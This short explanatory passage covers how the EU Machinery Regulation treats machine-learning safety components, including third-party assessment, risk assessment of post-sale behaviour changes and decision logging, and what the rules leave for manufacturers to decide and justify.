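The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 with a start date of January 2027, covers safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. In the adopted text, an independent notified body must assess any such component that performs a safety function. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve after sale. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must make sure this data is kept for a year.

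A threat predictor that retrains every night and can stop the robot to protect people seems to fall under these rules. It is less clear whether they cover a network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. In either case, the regulation doesn't specify how many wet floors to test, how to split the recordings or how many false alarms to accept. The manufacturer has to make these choices and justify them to the assessor.
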